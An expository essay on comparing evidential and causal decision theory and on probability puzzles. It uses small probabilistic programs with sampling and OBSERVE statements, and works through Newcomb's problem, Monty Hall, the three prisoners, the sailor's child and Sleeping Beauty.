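# Decision problems as probabilistic models: comparing decision theories with programs and string diagrams

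## What is a decision problem, and where do evidential and causal decision theory part?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its choice will lead to. A decision problem consists of a set of available actions, an uncertain situation, and a utility for each outcome (a number for how much the agent wants it). A decision theory is a rule for choosing an action in such a problem. The two best-known rules are evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT). They often agree, but they lead to different choices in a family of odd cases that philosophers have argued over for more than fifty years.

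Most of the argument has been in prose, but two recent papers write the problems as probabilistic models, from which anyone can calculate an answer. In *Evidential Decision Theory via Partial Markov Categories*, Di Lavore and Román (2023) draw each problem as a diagram of boxes and wires. In *A Simple Formal Language for Probabilistic Decision Problems*, Di Lavore, Jacobs and Román (2024) write each problem as a program a few lines long. To follow either paper, a reader needs a little probability and an exact statement of what an agent should maximise under each theory.

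### Probability and expected utility

A probability distribution gives each possibility a number from 0 to 1, and the numbers total 1. The conditional probability of A given B is the share of B's probability in which A holds as well:

P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B), as long as P(B) is above 0.

Conditioning on B therefore means discarding every possibility that conflicts with B and rescaling the rest to total 1.

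The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* describes a student deciding whether to study for an exam. She puts her chance of passing at 90% if she studies and 20% if she doesn't. If half of a hundred students in her position study, 45 of the 50 who study pass, as do 10 of the 50 who don't. Someone who learns only that a particular student passed can rule out everyone who failed, which leaves 55 students, 45 of whom studied. The probability that this student studied therefore rises from 1/2 to 45/55, or about 0.82.

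Bayes' rule is the general form of this calculation:

P(studied | passed) = P(passed | studied) × P(studied) / P(passed) = 0.9 × 0.5 / 0.55 ≈ 0.82.

The rule involves no notion of cause, and it works equally well for inferring earlier events from later ones. For example, passing an exam is good evidence that someone studied for it, though passing didn't cause them to study.

An action's expected utility is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. For the student, a dull week of study has utility 1 if she passes and −8 if she fails, while a week of fun has utility 5 if she passes and −2 if she fails. The expected utility of studying is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and that of not studying is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so she should study.

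Dominance reasoning, which prefers the action that does better in every possible state of the world, goes wrong here because the student's chance of passing depends on whether she studies. It recommends having fun, since fun is better for her both if she is going to pass (5 against 1) and if she is going to fail (−2 against −8). Both camps agree that this is a mistake, but they dispute what "depends" means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a coin of unknown bias that has just landed heads. The result is evidence that the next toss will land heads too, though it has no influence on that toss. Under EDT, this merely evidential kind of dependence counts when an agent weighs its actions, while under CDT only influence counts.

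### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the standard test case in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first published it in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (1969). In Nozick's description, you have "enormous confidence" in a being's power to predict your choices. The usual stakes are a thousand dollars and a million. Di Lavore and colleagues use $1 and $10, which keeps the conflict and makes the arithmetic easier.

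An agent faces an open box that holds $1 and a closed box that holds either $10 or nothing. The agent may take only the closed box ("one-box") or take both ("two-box"). Earlier, a predictor forecast the agent's choice. It put $10 in the closed box if it forecast one-boxing and left the box empty if it forecast two-boxing. The agent knows all of this and cares only about money, so an outcome's utility is its value in dollars.

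| | Predictor forecast "one-box" | Predictor forecast "two-box" |
|---|---|---|
| Agent one-boxes | $10 | $0 |
| Agent two-boxes | $11 | $1 |

EDT is the rule of choosing the action with the highest expected utility conditional on its being performed. For an action a and possible outcomes o,

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o), summing over the outcomes o.

Richard Jeffrey developed evidential decision theory (EDT) in his 1965 book *The Logic of Decision*. In a later chapter, *Decision*, he describes Newcomb problems as ones in which an agent sees its acts as mere symptoms of conditions it would promote or prevent if it could. EDT gives an act's correlation with an outcome the same weight whether or not the act causes the outcome. If an agent one-boxes, the predictor probably forecast that choice, so the closed box is probably full. With the 95% accuracy that the textbook chapter assumes, the expected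 payoff is $9.50 for one-boxing and $1.50 for two-boxing.

CDT is the rule of choosing the action whose causal effects have the highest expected utility. It has several formulations, and David Lewis's of 1981 is the easiest to turn into a model. Lewis starts from what he calls dependency hypotheses, here written k. Each is a complete account of how the things the agent cares about do and do not depend causally on what it does now. The agent is unsure which of them is true, and it averages over them:

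EU(a) = Σ P(k) × U(a under k), summing over the hypotheses k.

CDT weights utilities by P(k), which is the same whichever action the agent is evaluating, whereas EDT weights them by P(o | a), which can change with the action. In a chancy world, a hypothesis k need not fix the outcome of an action. *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* explains that Lewis denied that there is always a fact about what outcome an action would have had, but thought there was a fact about the chances. U(a under k) is then an average of the utilities of the possible outcomes, weighted by those chances.

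In Newcomb's problem, a causal agent needs to consider only two hypotheses. Either the closed box holds $10 whatever the agent does, or it is empty whatever the agent does. Let p be the agent's probability for the first. The expected value of one-boxing is 10p, and that of two-boxing is 11p + 1 × (1 − p) = 10p + 1. Two-boxing is worth exactly $1 more for every value of p, so a causal agent can choose it without any opinion about what is in the box.

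Other versions of CDT replace the hypotheses with the probabilities of statements of the form "if I were to do this, that would happen". Robert Stalnaker suggested this idea to Lewis in a 1972 letter. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the versions make the same recommendations wherever their background assumptions hold, and they all favour two-boxing here.

### The case for each answer

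The main argument for one-boxing is that one-boxers end up with more money. They have nearly always left with $10, while people who took both boxes have nearly always left with $1. If the only aim is money, it seems perverse to take both.

The argument for two-boxing starts from the fact that the predictor has already acted, so taking the open box as well adds $1 whatever the closed box holds. The textbook chapter develops this argument by imagining a friend who has looked inside the closed box and wants the agent to do well. The friend would advise taking both boxes in either case, since $11 beats $10 if the closed box is full and $1 beats nothing if it is empty. The agent knows what the advice would be before hearing it, so it may as well follow it now.

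Defenders of CDT reply that one-boxers win more because the predictor gives better options to people who are disposed to choose badly. A one-boxer who found $10 could have taken $11, whereas a two-boxer who left with $1 would have had nothing by one-boxing. The same chapter draws an analogy with air travel, where people who fly business class are richer than people who fly economy, but buying the more expensive ticket won't make anyone rich. A causal theorist can grant that people would benefit from becoming one-boxers before the predictor arrives, and still hold that two-boxing is the rational act once the boxes are in place.

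That reply explains the pattern of winnings but doesn't change it. An agent that learns it is about to one-box should still expect about $10, and causal theorists don't deny this. The disagreement is over the $11 and $0 cells of the table. With a good predictor, almost nobody gets these outcomes, and EDT gives them almost no weight. CDT gives the $11 outcome weight p, which may be large even though the agent is nearly certain that it won't get $11. Making the predictor perfect sharpens the disagreement but doesn't settle it. Some philosophers say that the choice is then between $10 and $1, while Howard Sobel holds that dominance still applies, since the one-boxer would still have gained by taking both boxes.

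### What the story leaves open

So far, applying the two theories to the same story has led to different answers. But the story is too imprecise to determine what either theory implies, and some disagreements in the literature come from readers filling in the missing details differently.

An evidential agent needs to know the predictor's accuracy for one-boxers and its accuracy for two-boxers, and an overall success rate gives neither. Nozick puts no number on the agent's "enormous confidence" in the predictor. *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (2008) turns it into a record of being right 90% of the time, which doesn't settle what EDT recommends. If nine people in ten take both boxes and the predictor forecasts two-boxing for everyone, it is right 90% of the time. But every one-boxer finds an empty box, so the expected payoff is $0 for one-boxing and $1 for two-boxing, and EDT favours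 two-boxing.

EDT's recommendation also depends on how the predictor works and what the agent knows about itself. Suppose the predictor bases its forecast on the agent's beliefs and desires, which then produce the choice. An agent that knows those beliefs and desires already has the evidence that its choice would have given it about the forecast. Its probability for a full box is then some p, the same for either action, and the EDT sums become 10p and 10p + 1, as under CDT. Philosophers call this the tickle defence, after the noticeable inner "tickle" that is supposed to carry the information. Ellery Eells used it to argue that EDT leads to two-boxing. Lewis objected that some agents lack this kind of self-knowledge, and Paul Horwich that an agent may know its beliefs and desires without knowing how they produce its choice. Both objections seem right as far as they go, so whether EDT recommends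 one-boxing depends on what information the agent has, which the usual telling of the problem doesn't specify.

What the agent has seen also matters. Di Lavore and Román conclude that EDT still prescribes one-boxing when both boxes are transparent. But the textbook chapter includes a question about why an evidential agent would pay the predictor a large sum not to reveal the contents, which makes sense only if the agent would two-box after seeing them. These two careful sources reach opposite verdicts from the same theory on what looks like the same situation, which suggests that they model the agent's observation differently.

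An evidential agent also seems to need a probability for its own choice, since P(o | a) has P(a) in its denominator, and Newcomb's problem doesn't specify that probability. Levi, in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, defends the view that nobody can coherently deliberate about an act and predict it at the same time. James Joyce, a causal theorist, thinks a deliberating agent can assign such probabilities, but that CDT doesn't need them.

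### What a mechanical comparison needs

Comparing the theories by calculation requires an encoding of the problem and, for each theory, an operation on that encoding that gives a number for each action. The encoding is the hard part. For instance, one could describe Newcomb's problem with the states "the predictor is right" and "the predictor is wrong". One-boxing then pays $10 or $0, and two-boxing pays $1 or $11. If someone uses these states as the hypotheses in Lewis's formula, with weights of 0.95 and 0.05, one-boxing scores 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 and two-boxing scores 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 11 = 1.5. These are EDT's values, although the formula is CDT's. The mistake is that whether the predictor is right depends causally on what the agent does, since the forecast is already fixed. Lewis knew that his formula gives different results depending on how the possibilities are divided, so he restricted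 it to dependency hypotheses. A person reading the story applies this restriction without noticing. A calculation can apply it only if the encoding marks which facts the agent can't influence.

Di Lavore and Román want an intuitive mathematical notation for decision problems and a step-by-step procedure for solving them under a given decision theory. The notation should express random processes and constraints (such as the forecast matching the choice), and make a theory's implicit assumptions explicit. Their procedure covers EDT, which they summarize with the question "Which action is evidence for the best possible outcome?" They leave a full comparison with other theories for later work, and note that CDT would require interventions, which set a variable from outside.

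Di Lavore and colleagues complain that the field has no common language or shared procedure for solving such problems, and that ordinary language lets readers infer different assumptions from the same story. They hope that a formal language will help people reach consensus. This hope is reasonable for disputes that come from different readings of a story, because two people who have written down different predictors can see that they were solving different problems. It is less clear how the language could help two people who accept the same table, predictor and value of p but still disagree about whether the $11 cell should count.

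## How does a program with sampling and observation solve a probability puzzle?

The Monty Hall problem is a better first test for a formal language than Newcomb's problem, because it has a single right answer that many people get wrong. In Newcomb's problem, people who agree on every probability can still disagree about what to do. Steve Selvin posed the Monty Hall problem in a letter to *The American Statistician* in 1975, and Marilyn vos Savant's column in *Parade* magazine made it famous in 1990.

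Di Lavore and colleagues spell out the assumptions that popular versions of the Monty Hall problem leave vague. A car is equally likely to be behind any of three doors (left, middle or right), and goats are behind the other two. The player picks the middle door. The host knows where the car is and opens a door that is neither the player's nor the car's, choosing at random if two doors qualify. He opens the left door and offers to let the player switch to the right one. People often mistakenly assume at first that each of the two closed doors has a probability of 1/2, so switching makes no difference.

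As a program, the problem takes four statements:

```
car  ← UNIFORM{L, M, R}
host ← CASE car OF
          L ↦ R
          M ↦ L with probability 1/2, R with probability 1/2
          R ↦ L
OBSERVE(host = L)
RETURN(car)
```

### What each kind of statement does

Someone solving the puzzle works down the program, keeping a list of possible cases and their probabilities. This list is a subdistribution, meaning that its probabilities total 1 or less. The total starts at 1, as in an ordinary distribution, and falls below 1 when an observation removes some of the cases. The difference between the total and 1 is the probability that an observation fails.

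A statement with an arrow introduces a new variable. The solver splits each case already on the list into one entry per value of that variable, and multiplies the case's weight by the probability of that value in that case. Programmers call this sampling, although the solver keeps every value instead of picking one at random. In *Unifying Theories of Programming with Monads*, the word "coin" in a coin-tossing program likewise denotes a distribution of outcomes, so two lines can both use it and still end up with different results.

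An OBSERVE statement removes every case that violates its condition. The remaining cases keep their weights, so the total weight falls. In the formal grammar, the condition is always an equation between two variables, so OBSERVE(host = L) is shorthand for creating a variable that always equals L and requiring the host's door to match it. OBSERVE follows three rules: the two sides of the equation can be swapped, either variable can replace the other in later lines, and observing that a variable equals itself changes nothing.

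RETURN ends the program and names the variables the question is about. The solver drops the other variables and adds up the weights of cases that are now the same.

The total weight left at the end is the validity, which is the probability that all the observations hold. Dividing each weight by the validity (normalisation) turns the subdistribution into ordinary probabilities. Discarding outcomes at each OBSERVE and rescaling at the end together amount to conditioning. If the validity is zero, there is nothing to rescale and the program gives no answer.

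### Monty Hall line by line

In each pair below, the first letter is the car's door and the second is the door that the host opens.

| Statement | Subdistribution after it | Total |
|---|---|---|
| car ← UNIFORM{L, M, R} | L: 1/3, M: 1/3, R: 1/3 | 1 |
| host ← CASE car OF … | (L, R): 1/3, (M, L): 1/6, (M, R): 1/6, (R, L): 1/3 | 1 |
| OBSERVE(host = L) | (M, L): 1/6, (R, L): 1/3 | 1/2 |
| RETURN(car) | M: 1/6, R: 1/3 | 1/2 |

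The player has the middle door, so the host has to open the right door if the car is on the left, and the left door if it is on the right. If the car is in the middle, he can open either, so that case splits into two cases of probability 1/6 each. Observing that he opens the left door removes the two cases in which he opens the right one. The remaining cases have a total probability, called the validity, of 1/6 + 1/3 = 1/2. Dividing by it gives a posterior (the distribution after taking the observation into account) of 1/3 for the middle door and 2/3 for the right one, so the player should switch.

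The table also shows why the answer of 1/2 is wrong. The middle and right doors are equally likely to hide the car at first, but the host must open the left door if the car is on the right, and opens it only half the time if the car is in the middle. He is therefore twice as likely to open the left door if the car is on the right. Without the OBSERVE line, RETURN would add the two middle cases together, and each door would have probability 1/3. The answer also depends on the host choosing deliberately. If he had opened the left door by accident, the two closed doors would be equally likely.

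### The same game without an observation

Gibbons and Hinze (2011) had already written Monty Hall as a program in *Just do It*, using Haskell, a language for building programs out of mathematical functions. Their program hides the car at random, picks the player's door at random, has the host open a door, applies a strategy (switch or stick), and returns whether the player wins. They then simplify the program by algebra. The car's door and the player's first pick form nine equally likely pairs. Sticking wins in the three pairs where the two doors are the same, and switching wins in the other six.

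Their program contains no observation. It computes a strategy's chance of winning before the host opens a door, whereas the 2024 program computes the probability that each door hides the prize once the player has seen the left one open. If the host chooses fairly, both give 2/3 for switching.

They can come apart with a different host. As a worked example, suppose the player has the middle door and that, when the car is also there, the host opens the left door with probability q. The observation then leaves weights of q/3 for the middle door and 1/3 for the right one, so the posterior for the right door is

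(1/3) / (q/3 + 1/3) = 1 / (1 + q).

This is 1/2 if the host opens the left door whenever he can, and 1 if he opens it only when he must. Over many games, switching still wins 2/3 of the time for every q, because it wins whenever the first pick was wrong. Gibbons and Hinze prove more generally that even a host who freely chooses both where to hide the car and which door to open can't change either strategy's chance of winning. But the probability of winning given the particular door he opened does depend on q. An OBSERVE line conditions on that door, so anyone writing one has to give q a value.

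### What a program means

The player's door was fixed in the example above, but it could also be an input. The program then has a different subdistribution for each door that the player might pick. If the observation is still that the host opens the left door, the results are:

| Player's door | Car's door | Validity |
|---|---|---|
| Middle | M: 1/6, R: 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Right | M: 1/3, R: 1/6 | 1/2 |
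| Left | no cases left | 0 |

The last row is empty because the host never opens the player's own door. In general, Di Lavore and colleagues define a program's meaning as a function from its inputs to subdistributions over its outputs, and each step inside the program is a function of the same kind. If σ(x) is the weight of case x so far, and f(y | x) is the weight the next step gives to y in that case, then the case (x, y) gets the weight σ(x) × f(y | x). If later lines use only y, its weight is the sum of these products over all x.

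Renaming a variable doesn't change a program's meaning, and neither does swapping two neighbouring statements, as long as neither statement uses a variable that the other introduces. For example, if the player's door is random, the lines that sample the car's door and the player's door can come in either order, but the host's line has to come after both. The order of the lines therefore only partly reflects the order of events in the story. These rules also make the notation a complete language for a family of algebraic structures, including subdistributions.

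OBSERVE(player = M) can also move from the end of the program to straight after the line that samples the player's door. This saves work because the solver no longer has to list what the host would do if the player had picked another door. Gibbons and Hinze use the same trick on the puzzle of placing n queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another. Their first program generates a whole arrangement and then tests it with a "guard", a statement that fails if its condition is false. A guard can move past any other statement, provided that a failure also cancels whatever came before it. By moving the guards, they derive a second program that stops building an arrangement as soon as two queens conflict.

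### When it is safe to normalise

Rescaling the fractions in each piece of a program to total 1 as soon as the piece is written can give the wrong answer, even though fractions that total less than 1 are awkward to carry through a long calculation.

A program can flip a fair coin, then always keep heads but keep tails only half the time. After the second step, heads still has probability 1/2 but tails has only 1/4, so the validity (the total remaining probability) is 3/4. Normalising at this point gives the correct probabilities of 2/3 for heads and 1/3 for tails.

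Now suppose someone normalises each step separately before joining them. The coin's probabilities already total 1, so they don't change. The second step's total is 1 when its input is heads and 1/2 when its input is tails. Rescaling both totals to 1 produces a step that never rejects its input, so the combined result is 1/2 for heads and 1/2 for tails. The original step can fail only on tails, so passing it is evidence of heads, and normalising the step by itself removes that evidence.

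Di Lavore and colleagues prove that a different shortcut is safe. The solver may normalise the running state (the whole list of cases so far) after every line, and the final probabilities come out the same. If n stands for normalising and "f; g" means doing f and then g, the result is

n(f; g) = n(n(f); g).

Normalising the state partway through doesn't change the final answer, because it divides every case by the same number. Later lines only multiply, delete and add weights, so this common factor remains until the last normalisation cancels it. In the failed method, the divisor was 1 for heads and 1/2 for tails, and factors that differ between cases don't cancel. The proof uses only the rules for copying and discarding variables, so it applies beyond finite lists of cases, wherever normalisations exist.

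A longer Monty Hall program, in which the player's door is also random, illustrates the result. The car and the player's door give nine cases, and the host's choice makes it twelve. Observing that the player picked the middle door leaves four cases with a total weight of 1/3. Normalising gives them weights of 1/6, 1/6, 1/3 and 1/3, the same as in the short program. Observing that the host opened the left door then reduces the total to 1/2, and normalising again gives a probability of 1/3 that the car is behind the middle door and 2/3 that it is behind the right one.

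A solver who normalises in this way loses the validity of the whole program unless she records each total before dividing by it. Here the totals are 1/3 and 1/2, so the validity is their product, 1/6, which is the probability that a random game goes as observed. She doesn't need this number to decide whether to switch.

Many probabilistic programming languages have a built-in command for normalising, but the 2024 language defines normalisation using its existing statements. A step n is a normalisation of f if running f only to see whether it fails, and then running n on the same input, gives the same result as running f. For each input, the total probability of n's outputs must also be either 0 or 1.

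### The Haskell versions and where they come from

Di Lavore and Román's 2023 paper includes a short Haskell library at the end. The library represents a subdistribution as a function that assigns an exact fraction to each value of a finite type, so the answers contain no rounding or sampling error. Its observe command takes a true-or-false condition and sets the weight of a case to zero if the condition is false, leaving the weight unchanged otherwise. A comment in the code calls normalisation "just a pretty printing", since the program carries unnormalised weights and rescales them only to display a result or compute an expected value. The library also has an argmax function, which tries each possible input and picks the one with the highest expected value, so a program that solves puzzles can also recommend actions.

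The 2024 paper has its own implementation, Observe, a small language inside Haskell. On his website, Román's note *exact inference in discrete probability* (2025) lists Observe with Dice and ProbLog, two other tools that calculate exact probabilities instead of estimating them from random runs. Another page, *An implementation of Newcomb problem*, reads the program with a custom parser. A third, *verifying probabilistic code from ChatGPT in observe*, includes a request for ChatGPT to write Newcomb's problem in Observe. The request describes only two primitives, one that makes a uniform distribution from a list and one that observes a condition.

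These programs draw on monads, an older idea in functional programming. Monads are a standard way of chaining computations that do more than return a value, such as those that involve chance or may fail. Gibbons and Hinze date the first published account of probability distributions as a monad to 1981, and credit the underlying observation to William Lawvere about twenty years earlier. In the monad for failure, a computation returns either a value or nothing. Combining the probability and failure monads gives subdistributions. The blog post *Bayes' rule in Haskell, or why drug tests don't work* presents Bayes' rule as a probability monad with failure added and the failed cases then thrown out.

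The arrow in "car ← …" also comes from Haskell. Programmers often call this style do-notation, but it is unrelated to the "do" operator that Judea Pearl uses for interventions in his theory of causality, so Di Lavore and colleagues avoid the name. The distinction matters for decision theory because a sampling line, unlike an intervention, cannot cut a variable off from its usual causes.

### What the language leaves out

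A program in this language is a finite list of statements that ends with RETURN. It has no loops or recursion, so a program can't express "toss a coin until it lands heads" by repeating a line. It also has no higher-order functions, so a program can't build a function and pass it to another part of itself. To compare strategies, an author has to list them in advance as the values of an ordinary variable. The CASE table in the Monty Hall program is outside the formal grammar and is shorthand for one named step. The language also lacks continuous variables, such as an exact length or time, because the 2024 paper gives its calculations only for finite lists of cases.

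Di Lavore and colleagues accept that their language is less expressive than the usual probabilistic programming languages, but think this may make it easier to use in discussions of decision problems. The trade-off seems worthwhile for the classic puzzles. Monty Hall needs four cases, and a reader who doubts the answer can check each of them by hand. But the number of cases can grow quickly. Ten independent variables with three values each give 3¹⁰ = 59,049 cases, which a computer can handle easily but a reader could not check on paper.

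## How does the choice of what to observe change the answer?

A finished program has one correct answer, but its author must first decide what to put in the OBSERVE line, and the language has no rule for that. Two conditions can both be true in a story, and both seem to fairly describe what someone has learned, yet lead to different probabilities.

### A host who slips

Rosenthal (2008), in *Monty Hall, Monty Fall, Monty Crawl*, changes one detail of the Monty Hall problem. The player picks the middle door as before, but the host slips on a banana peel and pushes the left door open by accident. Everyone sees that the car isn't there. Di Lavore and colleagues write this "Monty Fall" problem in three lines:

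```
car ← UNIFORM{L, M, R}
OBSERVE(car ≠ L)
RETURN(car)
```

Each door starts with a probability of 1/3. The observation removes the left door, so the validity is 2/3. Normalising gives the middle and right doors a probability of 1/2 each, so switching gains nothing. Rosenthal suggests that people who distrusted vos Savant's answer to Monty Hall may have had this version in mind.

The player in the original game also learns that the car isn't behind the left door. The two games differ in how likely the host was to open that door, given where the car is:

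| Car's door | Chance that a deliberate host opens the left door | Chance that a slipping host opens the left door |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 0 | 1/2 |
| Middle | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Right | 1 | 1/2 |

The last column assumes that the host is equally likely to fall against the left or the right door, wherever the car is. Adding this fall to the program gives six cases, each with probability 1/6. Observing that the left door opened and showed no car leaves two cases, with the car behind the middle or the right door, so the posterior is still 1/2 each. The validity drops to 1/3 because the host could have fallen the other way, but that doesn't affect the player's decision. Leaving the fall out of the program therefore doesn't change the answer, whereas leaving the host's choice out of Monty Hall changes it from 2/3 to 1/2.

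Pynes argues in *If Monty Hall Falls or Crawls* that Rosenthal's variant is logically equivalent to the original problem. It would be if the accident could only expose a goat. A car on the right would then force the host into the left door, and the last column would become 0, 1/2 and 1. The answer is 1/2 only if the fall could have revealed the car.

The three prisoners problem has the same structure as Monty Hall. A governor has pardoned one of three condemned prisoners, A, B and C, at random. A asks the warden to name one of B and C who will die. The warden, who never lies and won't reveal A's fate, answers "B". He had to say "B" if C was pardoned, but would have said it only half the time if A was. The remaining weights are 1/6 for A and 1/3 for C, which normalise to 1/3 and 2/3. The answer therefore doubles C's chance of a pardon and leaves A's unchanged, though A may think his has risen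 to 1/2.

### When the bare fact is enough

Grünwald and Halpern, in *Updating Probabilities*, give a general test for when it is safe to observe only the fact. They distinguish a "naive" space, which lists the possible states of the world, from a "sophisticated" space, which lists each state together with what the agent might be told in it. Building the sophisticated space requires a protocol, meaning a rule for what the agent is told in each state. Conditioning in the sophisticated space gives the right answer. Conditioning in the naive space is a shortcut, and it works for a report U if, for any two possible states w and w′ in which U is true,

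P(report U | w) = P(report U | w′).

After the report, each state w has weight P(w) × P(report U | w). If the second factor is the same for every remaining state, it cancels when the weights are normalised, and the result is the same as conditioning on the fact U alone. Statisticians call this condition "coarsening at random". Monty Fall meets it because the factor is 1/2 for both remaining doors, but in Monty Hall the factor is 1/2 for one door and 1 for the other, so it doesn't cancel.

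Grünwald and Halpern conclude that no protocol for the warden makes prisoner A's shortcut correct for both answers. The warden has to say "B" if C is pardoned, so the shortcut is correct for that answer only if he also says "B" whenever A is pardoned. But then he says "C" only if B is pardoned, so prisoner A should conclude on hearing "C" that he will die, but the shortcut still gives him a 1/2 chance of survival.

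They also prove that the shortcut is guaranteed to work, whatever the probabilities, only if no two possible reports can be true at once. *Safe Probability* (2016) traces the mistake in Monty Hall to violating this requirement. If the player has picked door 1, the possible reports amount to "the car is behind 1 or 2" and "the car is behind 1 or 3", which are both true if the car is behind door 1.

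The shortcut can be correct even when reports overlap. Grünwald and Halpern describe a process in which this is true, where someone picks a sensor at random, without regard to the state of the world, and the agent gets that sensor's reading. Monty Fall fits this description because the fall determines which door opens, and the open door shows whether the car is behind it. "Not on the left" and "not on the right" are both true if the car is in the middle, but the car's position had no influence on which door opened.

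A programmer can use the test to decide whether to observe a fact or model the report of it, but only if she knows the protocol, and sometimes nobody does. In the Judy Benjamin problem, a lost soldier is equally likely to be in any of four quadrants, two in Red territory and two in Blue. Her headquarters radios that if she is in Red territory, the odds are 3 to 1 that she is in a particular one of the two Red quadrants, and then the radio dies. Knowing which quadrant she is in wouldn't settle whether this message is true, so an OBSERVE line about quadrants can't express it. A fuller model would have to list everything headquarters might have said and when, and the soldier could hardly have drawn up that list beforehand. In one such model, by Grove and Halpern, the chance that she is in Blue territory stays at 1/2. Minimising relative entropy, a well-known rule for updating without a protocol,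 raises it above 1/2.

### The sailor's child

Puzzles about one's own existence make the protocol harder to identify. In *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, Neal (2006) describes a sailor who regularly visits two ports. A woman in each port wants to have a child with him, so he tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, he has one child with each woman. If it lands heads, he has only one child, with the woman whose port comes first in a guidebook he hasn't read. A child of his who knows all this, but not whether there is a half-sibling, wonders how likely it is that the coin landed heads.

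In the version by Di Lavore and colleagues, the child lives in port A:

```
coin  ← UNIFORM{H, T}
guide ← UNIFORM{A, B}
ports ← CASE (coin, guide) OF
          (H, A) ↦ {A}
          (H, B) ↦ {B}
          (T, A) ↦ {A, B}
          (T, B) ↦ {A, B}
OBSERVE(A ∈ ports)
RETURN(coin)
```

The coin and the guidebook give four cases, each with probability 1/4. The observation removes the case in which the coin landed heads and the guidebook lists port B first. This leaves 1/4 for heads and 1/2 for tails, with a validity of 3/4, so the child is an only child with probability 1/3. Without the OBSERVE line, the probability is 1/2. If the child later finds the guidebook and sees port A listed first, adding OBSERVE(guide = A) leaves 1/4 for heads and 1/4 for tails, and the probability returns to 1/2. Neal reaches the same result.

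The OBSERVE line in the program records only that the sailor had a child in port A, which the child knows by existing. Philosophers call such observations "anthropic" and disagree about whether they count as evidence. Di Lavore and colleagues claim that these observations need no special mathematical treatment and can go in an OBSERVE line.

A different author could write a program that treats "you" as one of the sailor's children, picked at random, who then learns where they live. This program samples a variable *me* uniformly from the ports where the sailor has a child, and observes that *me* is A. The case of heads with port A listed first keeps its weight of 1/4. Each of the two tails cases falls to 1/8, because a child picked at random from two lives in port A only half the time. Heads and tails then have equal weight, so the answer is 1/2 again, even though the program contains an anthropic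 observation.

Neal's best argument for a 1/3 probability of heads starts from the mother's point of view. She was certain to have a child if the coin landed tails and had an even chance if it landed heads, so having one makes tails twice as likely as heads. Nobody picked her at random from the women who had the sailor's children. The child has the same information as she does, so it would be odd for them to disagree about the coin. This seems to settle the sailor's child problem, but it's less clear that it settles the puzzle Neal designed the story to explain.

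### Sleeping Beauty

*Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* (Elga, 2000) describes an experiment in which researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. In the usual telling, if the coin lands heads, they wake her only on Monday, and if it lands tails, they wake her on both Monday and Tuesday. A drug makes her forget each waking, so she can't tell which day it is. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

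One program samples the coin, computes which days Sleeping Beauty is awake, and observes that she is awake on at least one day. This is true for both heads and tails, so the observation rules out neither outcome. The validity is 1, and heads has probability 1/2.

Another program includes the current day as a variable:

```
coin  ← UNIFORM{H, T}
today ← UNIFORM{Mon, Tue}
awake ← CASE (coin, today) OF
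          (H, Mon) ↦ yes
          (H, Tue) ↦ no
          (T, Mon) ↦ yes
          (T, Tue) ↦ yes
OBSERVE(awake = yes)
RETURN(coin)
```

The four cases each have probability 1/4, and the observation rules out heads-and-Tuesday. Heads occurs in one of the three remaining cases, so its probability is 1/3.

People who defend these answers are called halfers and thirders. David Lewis argued for 1/2 in a 2001 reply to Elga. He reasoned that Beauty should assign 1/2 to heads on Sunday, and that waking gives her no evidence about the coin because she already knew she would wake however it landed.

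Elga reaches 1/3 in two steps. If Beauty learned that the coin had landed tails, she would have no reason to favour Monday over Tuesday, so tails-and-Monday and tails-and-Tuesday must be equally likely. The researchers wake her on Monday however the coin lands, so they could toss it after that waking. If she learned that it was Monday, she should therefore assign 1/2 to heads, as with any fair coin not yet tossed, so heads-and-Monday and tails-and-Monday must be equally likely too. All three possibilities then have probability 1/3.

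The second step is awkward for halfers. Suppose Beauty assigns 1/2 to heads and divides the other 1/2 equally between the two tails wakings. When she learns that it is Monday, she rules out the Tuesday waking. This leaves weights of 1/2 for heads and 1/4 for tails, so her probability of heads rises to 2/3. Neal finds it ridiculous that she should be so confident of heads on a fair coin merely because the coin will decide whether someone erases her memory later.

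Halfers can object that the program with *today* in it assumes its conclusion. The probability of heads drops to 1/3 only because the program first gives a weight of 1/4 to heads-and-Tuesday, when Beauty is asleep, and then removes it. But Beauty, they can say, was never unsure whether she was awake. On Sunday she knew what day it was, and once she wakes she knows she is awake. Thirders can object that "awake at least once" leaves out that she is awake now. Both programs are correct as calculations, but each side would reject the other's as a description of Beauty's situation.

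The program with *today* doesn't match Elga's own explanation either, because it reaches his number by an ordinary update, which he doesn't think takes place. He holds that Beauty receives no new information, by which he means evidence that rules out a possible world, and that her probability changes because the current time has become relevant to what she should believe about the coin. He accepts that this conflicts with Bas van Fraassen's Reflection Principle, the rule that someone who is certain what she will believe tomorrow, and expects neither new information nor a mental mishap, should believe it today.

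### Conditioning on everything

Neal tries to reach 1/3 without a variable for the current day. His method, full non-indexical conditioning, conditions on everything one knows, including every memory and sensation, but only as the fact that someone with exactly those experiences exists. It leaves out "indexical" information, such as which person is me or which day is today. Beauty's two wakings would differ in small ways, such as her heart rate or the path of a fly on the wall, so any particular set of experiences has two chances to occur if the coin lands tails and one if it lands heads.

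A worked example shows how this changes the answer. Suppose the researchers paint Beauty's room each day in one of n equally likely colours, chosen independently, and she wakes to a red room. The observation is that she wakes to red at least once. Its probability is 1/n on heads and 1 − (1 − 1/n)² = (2n − 1)/n² on tails, so the posterior for heads is

(1/n) / (1/n + (2n − 1)/n²) = n / (3n − 1).

With one colour, Beauty observes only that she wakes at least once, and the answer is 1/2. With two colours it is 2/5, and with a thousand it is very close to 1/3. Neal claims that real experience always has enough detail to bring the answer very close to 1/3.

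Under the same formula, her probability for heads is 1/2 before she opens her eyes, if she has noticed nothing else yet, but she knows that any colour she sees will lower it. *A challenge for halfers* argues that it would be absurd for her to stay at 1/2, because she shouldn't need to look if every possible result calls for the same change.

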